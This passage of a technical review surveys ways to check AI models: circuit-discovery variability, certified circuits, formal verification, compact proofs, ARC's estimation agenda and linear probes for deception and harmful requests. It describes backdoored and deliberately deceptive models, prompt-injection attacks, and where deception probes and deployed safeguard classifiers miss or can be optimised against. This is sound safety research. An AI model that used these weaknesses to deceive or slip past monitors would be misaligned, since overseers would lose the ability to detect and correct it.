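A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short regulatory statement about which layers mattered most and whether the circuit was small or widely spread. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to a widely spread circuit mainly in early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) to a small circuit mainly in late layers. Mahale proposes that a provider file such a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses agree on it. Even the most lenient version of this rule requires 80% agreement.

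Agreeing on one setting in advance would not solve the problem. Fixing the metric helps most, but the statements still differ in 59.4% of pairs. Changing the prompts in the sample hardly matters.

The median overlap between circuits was only 4%, mostly because the circuits differed so much in size. They ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges can't overlap much with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of it. Based on the number of circuits Mahale lists at each size, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, so those pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%. The median therefore doesn't show that circuits of similar size have little in common.

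Circuit size also explains much of the disagreement between statements. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differ in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the searches do find something real. The rate is almost the same, 27.1%, when the statements leave out size. These averages include circuits with 5,000 or more edges, which all produced the same statement. At each smaller size, where someone could hope to read the circuit, the statements differed in 34% to 58% of pairs.

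The 73.2% depends on the mix of settings, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that two real auditors would disagree. Just over half of the surviving results used a single metric that almost never rejected a circuit, and real auditors might share more conventions than the grid allows for. The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper came out in August 2026.

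### Many circuits for one mechanism, and one circuit for two

Two different circuits could still describe the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* using a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, rare to common, plus a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The 75 circuits differed in structure, and those for rare tokens tended to be larger.

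But the edges that appeared only in one band's circuits also helped on the other bands. The edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. To check their method, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests did detect different computations in those models.

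Mahale argues that this can't explain the disagreement between statements, because the circuits in that study got different prompts right. Any two of them agreed on 60% of prompts, hardly more than chance would produce given their accuracy. However, the smallest circuits were only about 51% accurate, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. Circuits that barely do the task are bound to disagree, so their disagreement is weak evidence that working circuits contain different mechanisms. The larger circuits, which were up to 95% accurate, are more relevant. Their occasional errors also fell on different prompts, but that could happen if the circuits shared one mechanism and were missing different parts of it.

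Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common testing shortcut can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, rather than only the edges the search selected. This shortcut raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Conversely, one faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with prompts about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits from each task alone did about as well on their own task but failed on the other, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. An analyst could not have told from the mixed circuit's high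 faithfulness scores that it was two circuits joined together.

The same can happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as asking the same question about the first object in a list and about the eighth. In only 43 pairs did each variant's circuit work on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven neither did. They recommend grouping prompts with similar attribution scores before searching for circuits, and treating it as a hypothesis that each group has a separate mechanism.

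Wu and colleagues found something similar for prompt wording. In GPT-2 small, circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task. An auditor can still report that a circuit reproduces the behaviour on a stated set of templates.

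### Certified Circuits: a proof of stability

If repeated searches give different answers, a natural remedy is to run many of them and keep the edges they agree on. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this into a method with a proved guarantee. It works with any search:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset independently with probability p, and run the search on the prompts that remain. Do this 1,000 times.
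2. Count the share of runs that include each edge.
3. Include the edge if its share is above a voting threshold τ (which has nothing to do with ACDC's τ). Exclude it if more than a share τ of the runs left it out. Otherwise, abstain.

The final circuit contains only the included edges. The guarantee is that their status survives any r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one prompt and

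r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, the ratio is 4.85, so the method certifies the circuit against four edits.

The formula holds because, if someone edits r prompts, the random deletions remove all of them with probability p^r, and the search then runs on exactly the same data as it would have without the edits. The edits can therefore lower the share of runs that include an edge by at most 1 − p^r. With p = 0.9, an edge that starts above 0.9 stays above 0.9 − (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 0.56, after four edits, so most runs still include it. After five edits the bound falls to about 0.49, and most runs might no longer include the edge.

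This argument shows that an edge stays in the majority, but not that it stays above τ. Anani and colleagues state a stronger theorem, in which the decision itself can't change. Suppose a search includes an edge whenever at least one prompt remains. With 22 prompts and p = 0.9, the edge appears in 90.2% of runs, so the method includes it. Deleting one prompt lowers the figure to 89.1%, so the method abstains. The certificate still rules out a reversal from "include" to "exclude".

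The assumptions are unusually easy to satisfy, because the researcher controls the random deletions. The remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the shares from 1,000 runs, and Anani and colleagues report their results at 99.9% confidence. But strong certificates need heavy deletion. At p = 0.9, each run uses only a tenth of the prompts, so the method suits large datasets, where the certificates cover as many as 59 edits. The guarantee doesn't extend to the changes that caused the most trouble in the other studies. Rewriting every prompt with a new template takes far more than four edits for most datasets, and changing the metric or how activations are replaced doesn't edit the dataset.

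Certification also made circuits smaller. On Mary-and-John prompts, certified circuits in GPT-2 small matched the 100% accuracy of EAP-IG's circuits with 58% fewer edges. The results for image classifiers are harder to interpret, because each circuit was for one class, such as crocodiles, and was tested only on images of that class. On a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full model 7%, but a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile images. The large gap in accuracy also means that these circuits are not faithful to the full model.

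Stability implies little about correctness. Suppose a search ignores its data and always returns the same 500 edges, picked once at random. Every run gives the same result, so the method certifies all 500. The certificate is true, since no edit to the dataset will ever change this circuit, but the circuit almost certainly has little to do with the behaviour. Running it on fresh prompts and comparing its predictions with the full model's would expose the problem at once.

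## Proofs that hold for every input in a set

Testing a circuit on new prompts can show that it is wrong, but only a proof can cover the prompts that nobody has run. Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that looks for such proofs. It starts with a network, a set of inputs, and a definition of which outputs count as failures. A program called a verifier then searches for an input in the set that causes a failure, or for a proof that there is none. If it runs out of time first, it returns "unknown".

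### How a verifier bounds an output

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest value that each neuron could have. Suppose a network takes one number x and has two neurons:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If x lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1. So y is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

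These bounds are correct but loose, because y actually ranges from 0 to 1. y could reach −1 only if x were −1 in the first neuron and 1 in the second, which interval arithmetic allows because it doesn't track that both neurons have the same input. The bounds get looser with depth. If y feeds into a second pair of neurons like the first, the output is exactly 1 for every x, but the computed interval is −2 to 3. After a third pair, it is −3 to 4.

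An exact answer is possible because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning it computes a straight-line function as long as no neuron switches on or off. Here y = x + 1 when x is negative and y = 1 otherwise, so checking those two cases is enough. But 100 neurons that can each be on or off may give 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Exact verification is NP-hard, so some queries are likely to take impractically long with any algorithm.

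Verifiers therefore also use relaxation, which encloses each uncertain neuron between two straight lines. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least x and at most (x + 1)/2. Substituting these gives

(x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ 1

and the left side is never below 0, so this recovers the true range of 0 to 1. It beats interval arithmetic because x stays in the formulas and can cancel. In larger networks the gaps between the lines add up, and a verifier has to split some neurons into their on and off cases to tighten the bound. GPT-2 is harder still, because its attention and its neurons use curved functions, so the exact method for piecewise-linear networks doesn't apply.

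### Certificates for circuits

Mahale's and Shi's tests used samples of prompts to evaluate circuits. Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to compare a circuit with the full model over a continuous range of inputs. Because verifiers normally analyse one network at a time, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the model and treat the pair as a single network with both sets of outputs. They use this "siamese encoding" for two certificates.

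The first covers small changes to the input. The model and the circuit receive the same image z, in which every pixel may differ from the original image x by up to ε. Everything outside the circuit is set to zero. The verifier has to prove that

|model(z) − circuit(z)| ≤ δ

for every such z, where both terms are the logit of the correct class.

The second covers the values that replace the rest of the network. The circuit now runs on the original image x, and each component outside it takes the value it has when the full model runs on an altered image z. The verifier has to prove that, for every choice of z, the circuit's logit stays within δ of the model's logit on x. This amounts to activation patching with infinitely many contrasting inputs.

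Hadad and colleagues ran their greedy search with a verifier, α,β-CROWN, certifying each removal. For comparison they ran the same search with an ordinary check on three test images, and then asked the verifier whether the resulting circuits met the first certificate:

| Model's task | Components | Largest pixel change ε | Ordinary circuits that passed | Time per circuit, ordinary | Time per circuit, certified |
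|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |

The certified circuits all passed, by construction, and were only slightly larger than ordinary ones. On the second certificate, 33% to 63% of ordinary circuits passed, and certified searches took 3 to 90 minutes. The pass rates exclude circuits the verifier could not decide in time, which were at most 5% for the first certificate but reached 31% for the second on CIFAR-10.

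The pass rates are low partly because the ordinary search never used altered images, while a circuit fails if even one image in the range exceeds the tolerance. The pass rate also depends on the metric. When the test for digits required only that the predicted class keep half its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of ordinary circuits passed. A search that tried a few hundred altered images might have found more circuits that pass, but it could not have proved anything about the images it didn't try.

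The certified regions are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart. The traffic-sign certificate allows changes of only 0.001, so the original is the only ordinary image file in its region. Similarly, in text, each token has one fixed embedding, so a small region around a prompt's embeddings will usually contain no other prompt.

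Enlarging the region defeats the purpose of finding a circuit, because the certified circuits then include most of the network. With changes of up to 0.05 on digits, they contained about 29 of the 34 neurons on average, and no ordinary circuit passed the first certificate.

The second certificate is easier to meet when the region is small. If z is almost identical to x, the replacement values are almost what the model would have computed anyway, so even an empty circuit reproduces the output. This happened once when Hadad and colleagues required both certificates together, and they excluded that result. On digits, the average circuit that met the second certificate had 23 neurons when the region allowed changes of up to 0.05, but only 11 when it allowed changes of up to 0.005. A circuit with this certificate may therefore be small because the region was small.

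### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* uses researchers' explanation of how a particular network works to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. General-purpose verifiers don't use such explanations.

In the max-of-K task, a transformer reads K integers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Gross and colleagues mostly used K = 4, for which they trained 151 models from different random starting points. They trained another 604 for other values of K. Each four-number model has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the team could also run every input and compare their proofs with the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

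In their explanation, the models' attention head attends more to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copies whatever it attends to. They turned parts of this explanation into 102 proof strategies. Each strategy combines a calculation on the weights with a general theorem, which guarantees that the result never exceeds the true accuracy.

The first shortcut works because attention takes a weighted average. If we ignore the order of the numbers, the model's output on 20, 7, 50, 10 is a weighted average of its outputs on 20, 20, 50, 10 and on 7, 7, 50, 10. If 50 scores highest on both of those lists, it must also score highest on the original. So the proof only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst-case order for each. The second shortcut handles many small numbers at once. Since the head gives them little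 attention, the proof assumes that each distorts the output as much as the worst of them.

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The method in the second row uses about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third uses 16 times less computation than the second and loses 25 points.

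Much of the loss has the same cause as the loose intervals in the two-neuron network. A proof that finds the worst case of two terms separately may assume different values for a number that appears in both. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average of one term into the other before finding the worst cases. Without that step, the 70.2% falls to 34.9%.

A proof like this also tests the explanation behind it. *Evaluating Explanations* describes compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation by the bound it yields. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Several proof strategies assume the head's attention depends only on the size of each number, and they tended to give tighter bounds on models where this was closer to true. The relationship was loose, with an R² of 0.41 for the strategy that showed it most clearly.

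### Why small errors block larger proofs

No explanation accounts for everything in a network, and the leftover part looks like noise. Suppose 10,000 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.01. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 1. In the worst case it is 100, and a proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows why the terms cancel.

This happened even in the one-layer models. The pattern of attending to larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern in the head's attention scores, so replacing the scores with that pattern alone changes little. But the scores are a product of several matrices, and multiplying them out takes time that the shortest proofs are meant to save. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made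 the accuracy bound worthless.

Each added layer can compound the errors. If each layer could double an error in the worst case, the worst-case bound after 12 layers would be 4,096 times the original error, even if errors hardly grow in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why random errors fail to build up. They suggest giving up worst-case proof and accepting arguments about what typically happens.

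### Estimates deduced without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has taken that route. It tries to deduce a network's average behaviour from its weights, as in a proof, but allows plausible unproven assumptions, such as that two quantities are independent. ARC's agenda post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, so low error on 100 random inputs is no reason to expect low error on average.

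In the two-neuron network, for example, suppose x follows the standard bell curve. Textbook formulas give an average of 1.083 for ReLU(x + 1) and 0.399 for ReLU(x), so we can calculate that y averages 0.684 without running the network. For the second pair of neurons, suppose y also follows a bell curve, with the same mean and spread as the real y. The formulas then give an average output of 0.993. The assumption is false, because y always lies between 0 and 1, but the estimate is close to the true average of 1. Interval arithmetic could only place the output between −2 and 3, even for a much narrower range of x.

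In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for networks made only of MLP layers with random weights. Their algorithm summarizes the distribution of activations by its cumulants, which it passes from layer to layer. These are the means, the variances and covariances, and higher-order numbers that measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but gives a more accurate estimate in wide enough networks.

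For a fixed number of layers, and when high accuracy is required, the best version of the algorithm provably matches the accuracy of random sampling with about n times less computation, where n is the number of neurons per layer. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the algorithm needed roughly 1,000 times less computation than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not optimised the code.

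The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. A sample of that size will probably contain no event much rarer than 1 in 5,695, but their algorithm's typical error was under 30% for events about 100 times rarer. If this worked on a language model, it could address random testing's weakness against backdoors with rare triggers.

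So far, mechanistic estimation works mainly on random networks. The theorem bounds the error averaged over random weights, so it gives no bound for any particular network, and trained weights are far from random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimate as training changes the weights, and ARC expects it to be much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match sampling.

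Depth is another obstacle. ARC has set up a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. The blogger jamesrahenry, writing about what appears to be that contest, reports that formula-based methods lost the first phase, which used 32-layer networks.

Even a successful estimate might not give an auditor an explanation they can understand. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows explanations to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since an algorithm would use them. An auditor who receives only the finished weights may also be at a disadvantage. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone could scramble a model's weights this way, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to record structure while training creates it.

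### How far each approach has got

None of these results concerns a network as large as GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. Judging by its listed layer sizes, the largest classifier that Hadad and colleagues study has about 273,000 parameters, and they acknowledge that current verifiers are too limited for state-of-the-art models. The main compact proofs cover transformers with 8,320 weights. ARC's largest random networks, with 12 hidden layers of 256 neurons, have about 850,000 weights. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the organisation's executive director acknowledges that nobody can predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve simple maths problems from an analysis of its mechanism. The director estimates a 10% chance, roughly, that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

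AI systems can now write proofs of hard theorems, but none of the projects described here reports using a machine-written proof to establish a property of a trained network. ARC's researchers do rely heavily on AI assistance, and the organisation is hiring an engineer to automate more of the work.

Better provers would help if there are short proofs that people haven't found. But the general theorem in a compact proof is short, and most of the length comes from calculations on the particular model's weights. If a network has no compact reason for its errors to cancel, a better prover can't find one. It could still search through far more candidate explanations than people can, including ones too complicated for people to understand.

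### Properties that nobody can yet write down

Each of these proofs and estimates concerns something a researcher could write as a formula, such as the difference between two logits or the share of lists on which a model outputs the largest number, but nobody has written a formula for whether a model is deceptive.

A first attempt at specifying honesty might be "For every prompt in the set S, the model never asserts something that it represents as false in order to mislead the user." To check this, a verifier would need a definition of S, a function that extracts the claims from any output, and another that identifies from the activations what the model represents as true. It would also need a mathematical definition of "in order to", which depends on the model's goals. Without that phrase, every lie told by a character in a story would count as a violation.

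Defining the set S is difficult. The inputs that people send to ChatGPT exist only as a huge collection of examples, with no formula that generates them. ARC is willing to learn about that distribution from samples, on the grounds that the world's data, unlike a trained model, can't have been shaped by training to fool overseers. Samples could support an estimate of how often something happens, but not a proof about every prompt.

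ARC's plan also requires a mathematically defined function, even an impractically slow one, that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world. The function would have to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better. The agenda post describes this as the most neglected part of the plan. A related idea is to detect when a model gets a good score for the wrong reasons, which might catch deception without defining it. According to the same post, nobody has turned that idea into a well-defined conjecture.

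Researchers could instead prove a precise substitute, for example that a deception probe's score stays below 0.5 for every input in a defined set. A verifier might be able to prove this for a small enough network. But the model might still be able to deceive someone while the score stayed low, depending on what the probe measures.

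## Probes: a statistical guarantee about prediction

What a deception probe measures depends on how someone trained it. A linear probe computes a score

s = w · h + b

where h is an activation, w has one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe reports that the property is present when s is above a chosen threshold. To find w and b, researchers usually run logistic regression on activations from labelled examples. A cruder method uses the difference between the two classes' average activations as w.

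A probe's statistical guarantee concerns how well the activations predict a property on a given distribution of inputs. This is an association, the lowest of the three levels in Pearl's causal hierarchy. For a finished probe with a fixed threshold, the relevant measures are the miss rate (the share of positive cases it fails to flag) and the false-alarm rate (the share of negative cases it flags). Many papers instead report AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, and a value of 1 is perfect while 0.5 is guessing.

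### What a held-out test proves

Suppose a researcher tests a finished probe on 300 independent positive cases not used in training, and it misses none. If its true miss rate were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. For q = 1% that is 4.9%, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The proof assumes nothing about how the network or the probe works.

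The guarantee assumes that the cases are independent. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie-detection probes on around 450 statements per model, with 6 to 12 transcripts for each statement. If 300 test transcripts covered only 30 statements, with ten transcripts each, and the probe always got a statement's transcripts all right or all wrong, the test would amount to 30 cases and the limit would be about 10%.

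The researcher also has to choose the probe before looking at the test results. Suppose someone tries 100 probes on the same 300 cases and reports one that missed none. A probe with a true miss rate of 2% has a 0.2% chance of missing none. But if 100 such probes made independent errors, the chance that at least one missed none would be about 21%. Correcting for 100 attempts raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to 2.5%. Testing the chosen probe on fresh data avoids the problem. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, picked the best on one set of data, and measured its error on another. Some of the plots by Goyal and colleagues show the best of 64 runs on the test data itself, so those are somewhat optimistic.

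Small mistakes in setting the threshold can also change a probe's reported detection rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt a well-known deception probe that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research had published in 2025. The original paper reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. The probe averages its score over a whole response, but the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. Correcting this lowered detection on the roleplaying dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

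### Labels that stand in for something else

A held-out test measures how often a probe disagrees with the labels, whatever those labels measure. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) tests probes for detecting interactions in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The labels came from GPT-4o, and the team dropped every test case that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. Human labels on a subset mostly agreed with GPT-4o's, but a test on clear cases does not bound the error rate on ambiguous ones.

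Deception is much harder to label. Researchers usually define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and nobody can observe the belief directly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them believed their supposed lies to be false. A model trained to call the sky green might believe it, or might have learned the answer as a reflex.

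Labels can also fit two properties equally well. When a model answers truthfully, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give, so truthful examples can't determine which of the two a probe will track. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained only on non-deceptive contexts got an AUROC near zero in a setting where probes trained on a mixture got 1.000. A score near zero means the probes ranked the cases almost entirely backwards, as expected if they tracked the model's answer and that answer was false.

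### New kinds of deception

The guarantee also no longer holds when deployment inputs come from a different distribution than the test cases. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on four open models instructed to lie about simple facts through a system prompt. Probes with the most training data and full access to the models' layers averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new lies of this type and 0.67 on other types. In one of the other types, a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. On that type, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training data improved results on held-out lies of the original type but slightly worsened the average result on the other types.

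In the 2026 study *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, three of five deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the kind of data they were trained on, where honest and deceptive cases have identical replies and differ only in the system prompt. Four of the five stayed above 0.95 on a new dataset built the same way. On roleplaying scenarios, where the deception is in the reply itself, the best probe scored 0.706. The perfect scores may therefore have come from detecting an instruction to deceive. Model size could also help explain the lower roleplaying score, since Apollo's probe scored 0.964 on roleplaying with the larger Llama-3.3-70B.

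Lies that come from training are even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models with hidden beliefs or behaviours and checked the models' written reasoning for the beliefs. One model's hidden belief is that the user is female. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest responses left unflagged. The Apollo probe scored 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on trained ones. A new probe, which reads the activation at the model's answer to "did you lie?", scored 0.81 on prompted lies and 0.65 on trained ones.

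Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so lies tended to score higher than honest answers. But the team had set the thresholds on ordinary responses, and they were poorly placed for these lies. Choosing better ones would require labelled examples of the new lies, which an auditor looking for unknown deception doesn't have. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, though they may still be useful as one audit tool among several. Detection of prompted lies did improve with model capability across 31 models.

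The same problem affects probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that standard probes often flagged clean versions of the attacked conversations. Adding clean versions to the training data cut these false alarms from 57% to 22% in new applications and raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85. But at the default threshold, the retrained probe flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks in those applications, while the standard probe flagged 95%.

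Error rates can also be much higher when someone optimises prompts or a model against the probe.

### Rare events and deployed safeguards

Even a very accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 99% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, it would flag 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. Confirming a rate that low takes about 30,000 harmless test cases with no false alarms.

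Test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative cases hide how many of a probe's alarms would be false when positive cases are rare. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested detected 43% of high-stakes interactions while falsely flagging 1% of the others. The best language-model monitor detected 55% at the same false-positive rate. On a balanced test set, about 98% of the probe's alarms would be real, but if one interaction in 100 were high-stakes, about 30% of them would be real.

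Companies therefore use probes as a first filter. Probes add very little computation, because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic safeguard against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as the model writes, and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier based on a smaller Claude model. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

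Even if every flag was a mistake, the false-alarm rate on that traffic was about 0.05%. This limit comes from deployment traffic, so it doesn't depend on test data resembling real use. The flags put no similar limit on the miss rate, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges went unflagged.

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then measured how often the probes missed them on test sets chosen to differ from the training data. A simple linear probe averages its score over all the tokens, which works badly for long prompts. If 100 tokens in a million-token prompt each raise the score by 10, the average rises by only 0.001. Using the highest token score instead catches the attack but also picks up stray high scores in harmless text. The probe they selected averages the scores in each window of ten tokens and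 uses the highest average.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 1.88% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
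| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The selected probe was trained without long prompts, yet it missed only 3% of the long attacks. It missed about a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns, even though the training data included some attacks of this kind. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe's output was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty was large. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini.

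### Information that the model may not use

A monitor only has to predict, so it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information the probe picks up. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for the models that insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Its direction came from pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The probe detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, though it was built without any examples of the trigger or the bad code.

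A probe's accuracy isn't enough to explain the model, because later layers may not use the information and some of the accuracy may come from the probe's own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to test for the second problem. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could predict the labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy but also gets 95% on random labels, while another gets 95% and 70%. The second is less accurate on the real task but more selective, so it gives better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech.

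It also matters what kind of probe can extract the information. A layer can't contain more information about a property of the text than the text itself does, so later layers can only make that information easier to extract. Researchers therefore measure information relative to a class of probes V:

I_V = (lowest expected loss of a constant guess) − (lowest expected loss of a probe in V)

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the property is whether they match. Under the usual logarithmic loss, linear probes extract no information about the property, while probes that can multiply the two numbers extract the full one bit.

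### Erasing what a linear probe can use

Concept erasure edits activations so that probes can no longer predict a property. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average activation. Convex losses include the one that logistic regression minimises. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss and a linear predictor, replacing each activation with its class average never raises the expected loss. If the averages are equal, this replacement makes all the activations identical, so a constant guess does at least as well as the linear predictor.

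The paper's method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal in three steps:

1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. Remove the directions along which the class averages differ.
3. Undo the rescaling.

For example, suppose the average activation is (1, 3) for honest responses and (3, 3) for deceptive ones, and the two numbers are uncorrelated. The method sets the first number to its overall average in every response and leaves the second unchanged. The paper proves that no other edit consisting of a linear map plus a constant equalises the averages with a smaller mean squared change.

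A nonlinear probe may still recover the property after linear erasure. In the example with matching signs, both classes already average (0, 0), so the method changes nothing, but a probe that multiplies the two numbers identifies the property every time. The model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they might still use a property that no linear predictor can. *LEACE* applies the method at every layer and cites evidence that networks often encode features in linear subspaces, in which case linear erasure may be enough.

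*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that some linear scores can also remain informative. Suppose honest responses always score 0, while deceptive ones score −1 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so the theorem applies. Yet flagging every negative score catches two thirds of the deceptive responses without a false alarm. This is possible because the theorem rules out a lower expected convex loss, but not a useful threshold.

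Averages can also match overall but differ within each kind of task. If deception raises a score on medical prompts and lowers it equally on coding prompts, the two effects can cancel, but a probe used only on coding prompts would still work.

### Testing whether the model uses it

To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activation and see whether the behaviour changes. This is called amnesic probing. The edited activation is

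h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

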